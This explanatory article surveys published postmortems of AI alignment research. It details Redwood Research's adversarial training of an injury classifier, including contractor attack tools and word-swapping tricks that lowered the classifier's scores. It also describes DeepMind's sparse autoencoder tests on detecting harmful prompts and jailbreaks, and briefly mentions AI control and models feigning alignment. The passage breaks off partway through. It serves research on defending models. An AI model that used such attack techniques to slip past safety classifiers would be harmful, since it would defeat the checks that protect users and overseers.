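# Published postmortems of AI alignment research projects

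## What a research postmortem is and how to read one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. A *postmortem*, or *retrospective*, is a published account in which people who worked on a finished or abandoned project explain what it achieved, why it turned out as it did, and what they would do differently. Several alignment research groups have published postmortems.

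The field's discussion sites use much the same definition. The editors of LessWrong, a web forum, describe a postmortem on their *Postmortems & Retrospectives* page as a look back at past actions that identifies what worked, what didn't, and the causes of any failure. The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also covers whether and how a similar project should be run again. LessWrong's editors distinguish postmortems from posts about "updated beliefs", such as a researcher's post saying that they now think alignment is harder than it looked in 2020. The same researcher's explanation of how they came to spend two years on the wrong method would be a postmortem.

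In software engineering, the word has a narrower meaning. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident that covers its impact, the engineers' response, its root cause, and the follow-up work meant to stop it happening again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, is one example. Users had complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, was getting worse, and engineers traced the complaints to three changes they had made in March and April. One change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning at every turn from then on, which made the assistant seem forgetful. By April 20 the engineers had fixed or reversed all three changes.

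An incident report can compare a failure with an earlier version that worked. The assistant had worked before March, so undoing a change could show whether that change was to blame. A failed research method usually has no earlier working version, so researchers have to explain why it never succeeded, and it may be that nothing could have made it succeed.

### The terms, and one invented example

Most of these projects involve language models. A *language model* is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. The program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. Instead of writing rules by hand, developers train the network by repeatedly making small changes to those numbers to improve its predictions. When the model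 processes a sentence, each stage of the chain computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next. These intermediate numbers, called *activations*, contain the information about the text that later stages use. People can't read that information directly, and much alignment research tries to decode it.

Suppose a team wants to find the complaints among the emails an online shop receives. It plans to run each email through a language model and train a small detector on the model's activations. The team has 1,000 emails that people have already sorted by hand. It trains the detector on 800 of them, the *training data*, and holds back the other 200, the *test data*, because a detector that had merely memorized the training data would look perfect on it.

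Those 200 emails come from the same shop, so they only test the detector on messages similar to those it was trained on. Letters to a hospital would be *out of distribution*, meaning different in kind from the training data, and so would complaints disguised as sarcastic praise. Alignment researchers worry about this more than most people in machine learning do, because they have little or no training data for the cases they care about most, such as a model far more capable than today's or one that behaves well only while being tested.

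The team also needs a *baseline*, a simpler method that the new one must beat to be worth using. Here a program that counts words like "refund" and "broken" would do.

The new detector gets 160 of the 200 test emails right, and the word counter gets 180. You can't tell from these scores alone whether the idea has failed. Suppose the team tried several versions of the detector, gave each one enough training data, and found that the same code did fine on an easier task where activations were known to work. Then the test was good enough to have shown a benefit if there was one, and the result is *negative*, meaning it is evidence that the method does not do what the team hoped, at least for this model and this kind of email.

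But perhaps the team trained only one detector, once, on default settings, and it got a fifth of its own training emails wrong. The scores are still 160 and 180, but the result is *inconclusive*. Poor execution could explain it, so it is weak evidence about the method. The size of the test matters too, because with 20 test emails the same percentages would give scores of 16 and 18, and a two-email difference could easily be luck.

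The line between a negative result and an inconclusive one is not sharp. Researchers who have lost interest in a method can take a botched trial as proof that it doesn't work, while those attached to it can call any negative result inconclusive, since there is always something they might have done better. The distinction depends on how likely a competent second attempt would be to come out differently, which is a judgment that outsiders are often badly placed to make. Redwood Research, an alignment lab, judged its own project inconclusive, though a clear result would have made a tidier story. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote that the team had missed its goal but had not demonstrated a negative result, since poor choices in training could account for the failure.

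### Papers, progress updates and postmortems

A failed method can also be reported in an ordinary scientific paper. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested a popular tool for interpreting language models and found that simpler methods could match it on several of the tasks where it had looked promising. This is a negative-result paper about the method. The companion forum post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, also discusses the researchers themselves. They describe being repeatedly misled by good early results until they tried hard to build a strong baseline and the advantage disappeared, and they admit that they had wanted the tool to succeed. Their account shows how easily the same team could have published the opposite conclusion.

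Progress updates are harder to tell apart from postmortems. In a routine update, a team reports its recent work without judging the whole line of research. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team labelled a post on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "Progress Update #2", and much of it consists of loosely connected findings. But the full title begins *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, and the team explains why it is moving its effort elsewhere. The post is a postmortem despite its label because it contains a verdict on the research, the reasons for it and a decision about what to do next.

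LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* tag is not much help either. Most posts under it are about meetups, courses, lockdown, health experiments and spaced-repetition software in classrooms. A handful deal with alignment work, including a researcher's look back at a PhD and lessons from a failed startup called AISafety.com. Ziegler's post does not carry the tag, though it is about as clear an example of the genre as exists.

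### Why they appear on forums

Most of these accounts are on LessWrong, on organizations' own blogs, or on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for established researchers that the LessWrong team launched in 2018. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. In the launch announcement, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but they thought an online forum could now provide faster and more thorough peer review. They had asked 34 early users what they wanted to read. Informal discussion of research methods, and of why people choose one line of work over another, scored 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for new theoretical research.

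So postmortems had an audience, and the standards for their form were low. The rule of thumb in the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, is that anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab is welcome. A postmortem meets that standard much more easily than a journal's standard for a contribution. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave roughly this reason for posting their findings informally: they did not think the findings would make a good paper, but thought other researchers might benefit from them.

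Postmortems posted on forums are checked unevenly. At Google, senior engineers review the draft of every incident postmortem and ask, among other things, whether the stated root cause goes deep enough. Nobody is assigned to do this on a forum. Commenters do it if the post interests them, and sometimes they do it well. Under Ziegler's post, for example, a reader asked why the project was over when the team had so many ideas for fixing it, and got an answer. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for the field that began inviting papers in 2026, complain that experts rarely review any forum posts except the most popular ones.

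The journal announced in *An alignment journal coming soon* may not change much for postmortems, at least at first. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, planned to start with conceptual and theoretical work. A reader who asked in the comments about replications of experiments was told that the journal did not yet plan to support them. An account of an experiment that went wrong would probably have to be published elsewhere.

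### Earlier attempts in machine learning

Machine learning as a whole has the same problem, and some of its researchers tried to fix it before the best-known alignment postmortems appeared. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) is one of several complaints that the field publishes almost nothing but successes. This publication bias makes methods look better in the literature than they are.

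In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted *Retrospectives*, a workshop for a new kind of publication in which researchers returned to one of their own papers and told readers what they should now know that the original did not contain. The ML Retrospectives website offered sample admissions. In one, the authors had barely tuned the baseline. In another, they had tried the method on a second dataset, where it did not work well, and had left that out of the paper. Either admission could overturn a reader's opinion of a result, and the reader could not have learned it from the original paper.

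*Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the discussion at the workshop. Researchers had no systematic way to share sensible ideas that had failed, so they passed them on only in conversation with people they knew. Few formal venues accepted retrospectives, so researchers had little reason to write them. Some participants feared that admitting mistakes in public would damage junior researchers' careers, and the proposed remedy was for senior researchers to go first. The organizers called for submissions to two more workshops in 2020.

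A second series began in December 2020 with the *I Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop* (ICBINB, 2020), which asked researchers to bring a beautiful idea, explain why it should work, and suggest why it doesn't. The first meeting was for specialists in probabilistic machine learning, but the series has since widened. For 2026, the organizers chose the limits of large language models as the theme, invited failed attempts to overcome them, and listed failures of safety training among the topics.

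Each submission to these workshops covers a single paper or idea. An alignment postmortem often covers more, such as a project that produced several papers or none, or all of an organization's work over a year. It also tends to end with a decision about where people and money go next, which a workshop paper doesn't particularly need.

### Questions to ask of any account

Because the accounts differ so much in form, it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

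- What did the team try?
- What did they find?
- What cause do they give for the outcome?
- What did they decide to do about it?
- What is missing?
- What happened next?

The question about causes is usually the hard one, and the kind of evidence behind an account limits how well anyone can answer it. If a project ran experiments, a suspected cause can in principle be tested, though often nobody has done so. Redwood and DeepMind ran experiments, as did OpenAI with debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which two AIs argue opposite answers before a human judge. The changes a team says it would make are guesses until someone runs the project again with those changes.

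In theoretical work, a proposal can fail because someone describes a situation in which it would go wrong, as in the Alignment Research Center's prize for ways to train an AI to report what it knows. A reader can check that argument without any equipment, though this doesn't settle whether the situation would ever arise. When organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Conjecture, or their former staff, review the organization's own research, the evidence is largely testimony. These writers know things no outsider could find out, but they also have reputations and friendships at stake. Knowing the outcome also makes them prone to hindsight bias, the feeling that it was foreseeable.

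Some omissions in a postmortem are easy to spot, such as a baseline nobody tuned, a test on unfamiliar data that nobody ran, or the number of versions the team tried before the one it describes. Another is how much time and labor the project took, which matters because a method that failed after one person spent three weeks on it has been tested less thoroughly than one that failed after a whole team spent two years. Readers nearly always have to learn what happened next from other sources, because a postmortem comes out when the project stops, before anyone can know whether the new direction will go better.

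## Redwood Research's account of its injury classifier

Redwood Research started as a nonprofit in 2021 and began its first big project that August. Developers usually train a model to do well on average, which is fine when a bad answer does little harm. Redwood was thinking about future systems that could do irreversible damage with a single bad action, so it wanted to learn how to train a model that never makes one particular kind of mistake.

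The team could not practice on real catastrophes, so it used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in. The system had to continue pieces of fan fiction without anyone in the story getting hurt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call this choice arbitrary in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They needed a task that small models could do reasonably well and that people without special training could judge. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, had proposed the project.

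The method was *adversarial training*, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. If the search covers enough of the ways a model can fail, the training should also remove failures that nobody found.

### A filter for fan fiction

The system combined two language models. The *generator*, which the team had trained further on stories from fanfiction.net, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The *classifier*, a much smaller model, read all four sentences and estimated the probability that someone was injured in the new one. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

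Contractors labelled 166,210 of these four-sentence snippets to make the training data, and about a tenth contained an injury. They had to judge each snippet by its most natural reading. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Damage to skeletons and robots didn't count, which led the contractors to ask about borderline cases such as vampires and the Terminator.

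Much of the system's reliability came from the classifier's threshold. A filter that rejects everything is perfectly safe, so the team first decided how much quality it was willing to give up. It had people compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones. If they preferred the filtered version half the time, filtering had not reduced quality. The team then picked the strictest threshold at which it could be confident that people would prefer the filtered version more than 48% of the time.

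That threshold was about 0.2%, and the system rejected any sentence that scored higher. It discarded about a quarter of all harmless sentences, yet people still preferred its output about 49% of the time. A story can continue in many ways, so losing some of them hardly matters, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that strict filtering may reduce quality more on other tasks.

### How contractors attacked it

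An early classifier let through a sentence in which the narrator drops a baby while running. To find more failures like this, the team hired contractors to write snippets in a web page that showed the classifier's score. The contractors could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%, if they still believed it described an injury. This gave the team 1,492 snippets for training, and the team then produced another 12,514 by using GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, to reword them.

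For the last round, the team built a tool to help contractors edit a snippet that contained an injury until the classifier's score dropped. The tool highlighted in yellow the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word showed possible replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top. In one example, a man tries to slash a boy, the score is 68%, and the contractor can try changing "sword" to "machete", "scythe" or "hammer". This round added 4,904 snippets.

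For the final comparison, the team trained four classifiers. The first used only the original stories, and each later one added another round of attacks. The team removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added, so that a later classifier couldn't do better just by having more data.

While collecting training data, the team counted an attack as successful if it scored no more than 5%, but the finished filter rejected anything above about 0.2%. Many of the "successful" attacks would therefore not have got past the finished filter. The looser limit brought in more data, but Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the data may have been less representative of the filter's actual failures.

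### What the team measured

The team tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets from random stories, 2,447 of which contained an injury. It also timed contractors as they tried to fool the classifiers.

| Measurement | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated rate of injuries after filtering (95% interval) | 0.003% (0 to 0.007%) | 0.002% (0 to 0.006%) |
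| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes per successful attack, without the tool | 20 | 44 |

Nearly all the improvement on ordinary stories came before any adversarial training. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained an injury. A conventionally trained classifier with a strict threshold cut that to an estimated 0.003%. It missed only two injuries in the test, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit from adversarial training.

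The final classifier also missed two. Both classifiers missed a line about remembering a past life, which technically implies that somebody died. The original also missed a line revealing that a character called Alex was dead. The final classifier caught that line but missed a remark that someone hadn't looked so good last time, which could refer to an injury or to drinking.

A reader of Redwood's announcement suggested choosing a task in which wrongly rejecting a sentence also matters. That would rule out a very low threshold, so failures would be more common and it would be easier to see whether training had reduced them. Daniel Ziegler agreed that this might have been wise, but added that the four classifiers hadn't differed much at looser thresholds either.

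The timings look better for adversarial training, since contractors took about twice as long to find a successful attack afterwards. The final classifier also stopped most of the attacks that had worked on earlier classifiers. The attacks that still got through seemed milder, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

The measurements without the tool are from the final version of the paper, which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later in 2022. In the first version, the evidence for the tool was an informal trial with a single contractor, who produced one successful attack every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it. The team reported this as a tenfold speedup. In the larger trial, the tool made contractors between 1.5 and 1.7 times as fast.

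### How many samples a rate of 0.002% needs

A rate of 0.002% is one failure in 50,000, and it takes a great deal of reading to confirm a number like that. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and someone checks *N* sentences that the filter has passed. The chance of finding no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

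For small *p*, taking logarithms gives *Np* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Setting 3/*N* equal to 0.00002 gives *N* = 150,000. Redwood would have had to check 150,000 sentences that had passed the filter and find no injury in any of them. It put the cost of labelling 30,000 samples at about $10,000, so labelling 150,000 would have cost about $50,000.

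Redwood's test was smaller than that. It started with 100,033 unfiltered snippets, and the filter rejected about a quarter of them, leaving roughly 75,000. Zero failures among those would have shown only that the failure rate was below 0.004%. With two failures, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, and the bound rises to roughly 0.008%.

This is a simplification, because the real system keeps generating completions for the same prompt until one passes, and Ziegler and colleagues weighted their estimate to account for this. They also warn that their intervals are probably too narrow, since a few missed failures could have raised the rate substantially. Showing that adversarial training had lowered the rate from 0.003% to 0.002% would have been much harder still, because by the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small requires about four million samples from each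 system.

### The announcement and the correction

Redwood announced the results on its blog and on the forums in May 2022. According to the announcement, finding a failure in the original classifier would cost about $10,000 by random sampling and about $8 with a contractor using the tool, so the attack looked about 1,000 times cheaper. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. Ziegler agreed, and said that contractors had since been compared directly with and without the tool, and that it helped by about a factor of two.

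Another reader asked whether the project had worked at all. They had hoped robustness would increase by many orders of magnitude, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. Ziegler replied that he wished the post had said more about this. He thought the team had made real progress on defense, though less than he had hoped, and guessed that a person without tools would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure. He added that 4,900 examples were not many for a model of this size, and that he expected much bigger models to learn more from each example.

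Ziegler led the project after working as an engineer on OpenAI's alignment team, according to the August 2022 podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). In the retrospective he published on September 17, Ziegler wrote that the tone of the announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. The team also added a notice to the top of the announcement, which is still there.

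He did not explain how the tone had come about. His colleague Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, did so more than three years later, when he and Greenblatt discussed the lab's history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026). Shlegeris recalled a lot of pressure to project strength and competence. Anthropic had recently started and was competing with Redwood for recruits, and Redwood wanted to be the obvious place for safety researchers to go. He now considers this a mistake and thinks Redwood should have attracted people by being unusually accurate. He also said that he hadn't been closely involved in the release, so his account is better evidence about the mood at Redwood than about who chose the wording.

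### What the follow-up experiments found

After publishing the paper, the team ran some quick checks. They made the results look worse.

The team checked how the classifier scored the tool-assisted snippets among the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. Human labelers had marked 79% of the tool-assisted snippets in the training data as injuries. The classifier scored more than 99% of those held back for validation as harmless, meaning it gave each no more than a 50% chance of containing an injury. Ziegler concluded that the models had been too small to learn much from the examples.

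This is consistent with the longer attack times. The real filter rejected anything above 0.2%, so it would have stopped a snippet with a score of 1%, even though this check counted that snippet as harmless. Adversarial training seems to have raised some very low scores enough for the filter to reject them, but not enough for this check to count them as harmful.

Ziegler calls this a failure to fit the data, but the 99% figure is for held-out examples and has two possible explanations. The classifier may have failed to learn even its training examples, which would suggest that the model was too small or the training went badly. Or it may have learned those examples without improving on similar ones, which would be more worrying for the method. Scores on the training examples would help to tell which happened, but the retrospective doesn't give them.

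Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, also tested the classifier by attacking it himself. In about 40 minutes he produced a snippet in which two characters talk peacefully about a garden, after which "his eyes exploded, and he died instantly". This is an injury under any reading of the definition, but the classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter. Thomas had written part of the continuation by hand, so the generator might never have produced it. The team had allowed this kind of attack from the beginning because it expected that a future AI working against its developers would look for gaps in a filter that an ordinary model would never hit by chance.

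A commenter, Quintin Pope, tried the snippet on GPT-3. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when he asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it identified the exploding eyes when he prompted it to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he wasn't surprised a different model succeeded, because he had built the snippet to fool this particular classifier. He wrote that the relevant question was how easily someone with Redwood's tools could find a failure in whatever model they were attacking.

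Thomas was right about that, which makes his example fair. Anyone can find a second model that passes a test designed to break the first. Pope's reply suggested instead that step-by-step reasoning might make a classifier harder to fool in general, since GPT-3 had fallen for the same trick without it. Testing this would have meant attacking a reasoning classifier directly, but Redwood's tool needed a continuous score to lower, and GPT-3 was giving yes-or-no answers. Another commenter, Sam Marks, sketched a way to get a score from such a system, but nobody in the thread reported trying it.

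### The proposed causes

The retrospective gives several reasons for the disappointing result, under the label "informed speculation".

One explanation is that the contractors' attacks were too mild. Redwood had told them to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote snippets that only just qualified. In a typical snippet, a character remarks that somebody made it look easy yesterday, implying that another throat had been slit the day before. Ziegler doesn't blame the contractors, who did what they were rewarded for. He thinks that rewarding them for blatant injuries would have given the classifier a better chance of learning to stop the worst failures.

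That is plausible, but the original training data already contained thousands of injuries from ordinary stories, and the classifier still failed to flag the exploding eyes, perhaps because of all the peaceful text around them. Training on more blatant examples might have fixed this weakness in general, or only for scenes set in gardens. To find out, Redwood would have had to pay for a new dataset and train on it. It listed the question for later experiments with simpler tasks.

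Another suspected cause is that the team retrained too rarely. It updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the tool. Many of them found a trick that worked and kept using it. With frequent retraining, each trick would soon have stopped working, and they would have had to look for new ones.

Updates may have mattered, since Ziegler and colleagues reported that the time per successful attack rose from 13 to 22 minutes after that one update. But Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks. That would make it more likely to flag text that looked like an attack, but no better at spotting injuries elsewhere. The timings without the tool can't rule this out, because the final classifier had also trained on handwritten attacks.

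The existing data couldn't answer the question, because people write different attacks against a classifier that keeps changing. Redwood would have had to bring the contractors back and collect all the data again in small batches.

The remaining complaint is about the task itself, and it mainly questions whether success might have meant much, rather than explaining why the classifier failed. A classifier that doesn't understand a sentence can let an injury through by accident, and a bigger model would make fewer such mistakes because it reads better. Using one would have improved Redwood's results without teaching Redwood much about alignment, where the main worry is a model that fully understands what it is doing.

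The team had seen the problem in the first weeks and planned to ignore a missed injury if the generator hadn't understood the sentence either. In one snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation reads, "A few did. And they were successful." Smaller models continued the story as if Fil were unhurt, so the team didn't count the classifier's miss as a serious failure. But it never found a precise way to define which misses to ignore, and the published results count every injury the classifier missed.

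In the retrospective, Ziegler proposed to count only injuries that the new sentence describes vividly, and to train the generator itself not to write them. A model too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail, and any model that did fail would be capable enough to learn to stop. The original plan had included training the generator, but the team dropped that step, explaining in the May announcement that a filter could do the same job with little extra overhead. The team later added a note to the announcement that it no longer fully stood by that reasoning.

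Redwood tested none of these explanations on the injury task. When Rubi J. Hudson asked in the comments why the project was over, Ziegler answered that the team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks. Ziegler also said that making all the changes, particularly the new definition and the switch to training the generator, would basically mean starting over.

### Why the authors deny having shown a negative result

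The project's details support Ziegler's view that the result was inconclusive. The classifier learned little from its adversarial examples, and the team collected mostly mild ones against a target that rarely changed, so a competent second attempt might have gone quite differently.

He did draw a narrower conclusion, that nobody should expect to get robustness "easily" in a hard setting while making lots of mistakes. The evidence supports this. Attack time did double, but this was a small gain, and one of the lab's leaders still produced a gruesome failure in under an hour.

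However, the denial protects the method from blame, and the team remained excited about adversarial training. Its belief that better execution might have worked depends on the same untested explanations. The team also didn't say in the retrospective what result would have persuaded it that the method was at fault. Setting a standard for the next attempt, such as a minimum time to find a blatant failure after ten rounds of retraining, would have made it harder to blame a second disappointing result on poor execution.

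### The 2023 critique

On March 31, 2023, an anonymous account called Omega published a long critique of Redwood on the EA Forum. Much of it concerned funding, staffing and working conditions, but it also discussed the injury classifier. The contributors called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial inputs, mostly without success. On a standard image benchmark, even the best defended models still misclassified more than half the pictures when these were altered in ways a person could barely see. Redwood had set itself a harder problem by letting attackers write anything they liked. The contributors thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading the literature more thoroughly and talking to specialists.

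Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, disagreed with part of this. He wrote that after any ambitious project fails, someone can tell a convincing story about why it was bound to fail, and that people had predicted failure for many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but executed the project poorly. It had taken on two ambitious goals at once: defending against unrestricted attacks and using a definition of failure that only humans could apply. He considered the second goal somewhat arbitrary and would have started with the simplest case that allowed unrestricted attacks.

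The contributors replied that they hadn't meant to criticize the choice of problem and edited the post to make that clearer. They still thought the team should have brought a new idea to such a well-studied subject.

A commenter posting as dan h questioned the comparison with image research, arguing that a better one was earlier work at Meta and elsewhere in which people had hunted for failures in text models. A member of the Redwood team agreed, and reported personally fooling one of Meta's models by hand in about ten minutes but needing the tool to fool Redwood's. This is one person's experience with two models built for different tasks, so it supports only the claim that Redwood's classifier was fairly robust by the standards of the time.

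Thomas replied on behalf of Redwood. He shared many of the post's concerns but disagreed with important parts of it, and he blamed the lab's low research output partly on weak management.

### What Redwood did next

In the retrospective, Redwood promised experiments on simpler tasks, where a program could check automatically whether the model had failed. The team hoped to learn whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and how often a model needs updating. Steinhardt, who advised on this work, wrote in his reply to the 2023 critique that after several months the team had made less progress than it wanted and stopped. He thought it should have decided to stop within one or two months. He said the team lost some of the time because it did not know the literature, including a few weeks on what turned out to be a version of a standard problem. His account partly supports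 the critique's point about background reading.

In late 2021, before publishing any results from the injury project, Redwood decided that the project had gone pretty well and split its staff between adversarial training and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Shlegeris now thinks that judgment was perhaps premature. The lab's main subject later became AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their developers.

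Ziegler had asked what would have made the classifier more robust. In a conversation with Greenblatt published in 2026, Shlegeris instead asks why a new lab put everyone it had, about six people at first and then more, into one large project for six months before cutting the team to four. He wishes Redwood had assumed it would be bad at its first machine learning paper and had picked a project of about a month, so that doing it badly wouldn't matter much. He would also have published sooner.

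These lessons were drawn in hindsight and can't be tested directly, but they are consistent with what went wrong technically. A team that had finished a one-month version of the project would probably have noticed that its classifier wasn't learning from the attacks before collecting thousands of them.

The project seems to have had little influence on the best-known later work that resembles it, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These filters block attempts to get dangerous information out of a chatbot, and their developers also used people to search for failures. When Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether Redwood's paper had helped, Perez said it hadn't been very influential. This account is secondhand, and it concerns the paper more than the retrospective.

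Later posts that link to Ziegler's retrospective include a 2023 textbook chapter on unrestricted adversarial training and two essays from the same year on how vulnerable AI systems are to attack. These links don't show that anyone changed an experiment because of the retrospective. In 2023 or later, a reader asked under the post whether Redwood planned to repeat the work with the larger models that existed by then, and got no reply.

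## Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders

Redwood never established whether its method or its execution was at fault. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined that question more carefully when it tested the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a tool for reading a language model's activations. The answer mattered a lot to the team, whose first progress update, in April 2024, named two main goals: to build SAEs for larger models and to do more basic research on them.

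In August 2024, the team released more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2, a family of downloadable language models. Training them took over a fifth as much computing as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, according to Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) in *Gemma Scope*. On March 26, 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task. Seven of the eight people who signed that report were evaluating an approach they had worked on themselves in Gemma Scope.

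### How a sparse autoencoder works

The activations at one point in a language model form a list of numbers, *x*. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the list hard to interpret. A popular explanation, called *superposition*, is that the model has to represent more concepts than the list has numbers. It therefore gives each concept a *direction*, a fixed pattern across the whole list, and adds together the patterns for the concepts that are present. Only a few concepts apply to any one piece of text, so the patterns seldom interfere with each other.

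An SAE tries to take the sum apart again. It is a small neural network in two halves. The *encoder* turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are tables of adjustable numbers, and *b* and *c* are lists of them. Each entry of *f* is a *latent*, and each latent has its own direction, given by a column of *D*. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results. The columns together form the *dictionary*. Gemma Scope's dictionaries have between about 16,000 and about a million latents.

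The function σ removes weak responses. Gemma Scope uses a version called JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold. A response below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it is unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, a response of 0.3 becomes 0 and a response of 0.7 remains 0.7.

Training adjusts all these numbers, thresholds included, to make the following *loss* as small as possible on billions of words of text:

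*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. In the second term, ‖*f*‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents, and λ is the penalty for each. Activating another latent lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than λ. Earlier SAEs penalized the total size of the latents instead of their number. That makes training easier but also shrinks the latents, which harms the reconstruction, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*.

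Suppose the activations are only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which uses two latents and has a penalty of 2λ. It could also rebuild them exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which uses one latent and has a penalty of λ, so training favors the second solution.

### The hope that latents were the model's own concepts

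An SAE is trained without labels for what its latents should represent, so researchers read the passages on which a latent is most active and guess what it stands for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe a latent that responds to apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. The latent therefore had a meaning people could recognize, and its effect on the model's predictions seemed to match that meaning.

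Cunningham and colleagues assumed that a model's activations are sums of unknown "ground truth" features, and they wanted a dictionary with a close match for every feature. Such a dictionary would let a researcher list everything a model was representing at a given moment, including things nobody had thought to check for.

There is no ground truth to check an SAE's latents against. The loss measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations and how few latents it uses, but neither shows that a latent is a unit the model itself uses. In the example above, training favors (0.6, 0.8) because using one latent instead of two lowers the loss. The same would happen even if the model used two separate features that often occur together.

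In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a dictionary that was unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They found that smaller SAEs were incomplete, because larger ones contained latents with information the smaller ones had missed. Many latents in the larger SAEs could also be broken down into simpler ones. For example, a latent for Einstein split into latents that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

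Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-authored that paper. By the following month, Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were clearly far from capturing a model's true concepts, and they weren't sure that such concepts exist.

### Choosing a practical test

SAEs could be useful even if they were imperfect. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs could eventually help with hard problems, such as telling whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already enable something that simpler methods don't. The team therefore looked for a task that it could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage.

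The report also described what would have counted as success, which Redwood had not done. Ideally, the SAE would have beaten a well-built baseline, but the team would also have found a close result encouraging if the SAE was doing something genuinely different. The team published this standard in the same post as the results, so readers have to trust that the team held it before seeing them.

The team decided to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues had already listed a related question as an open problem, asking whether SAEs could help detect *jailbreaks* when compared with fair baselines. Jailbreaks are texts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

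A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied. For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. It added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. It also made some requests harmless without changing their wording, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them, so a detector that reacted to alarming vocabulary would misclassify them.

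This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution (OOD). They came from different collections and used held-out jailbreaks and different ways of making a harmful text innocent, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

### Linear probes, sparse probes and AUROC

The baseline was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that gives each number in the activations a weight and adds up the results:

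*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *t*

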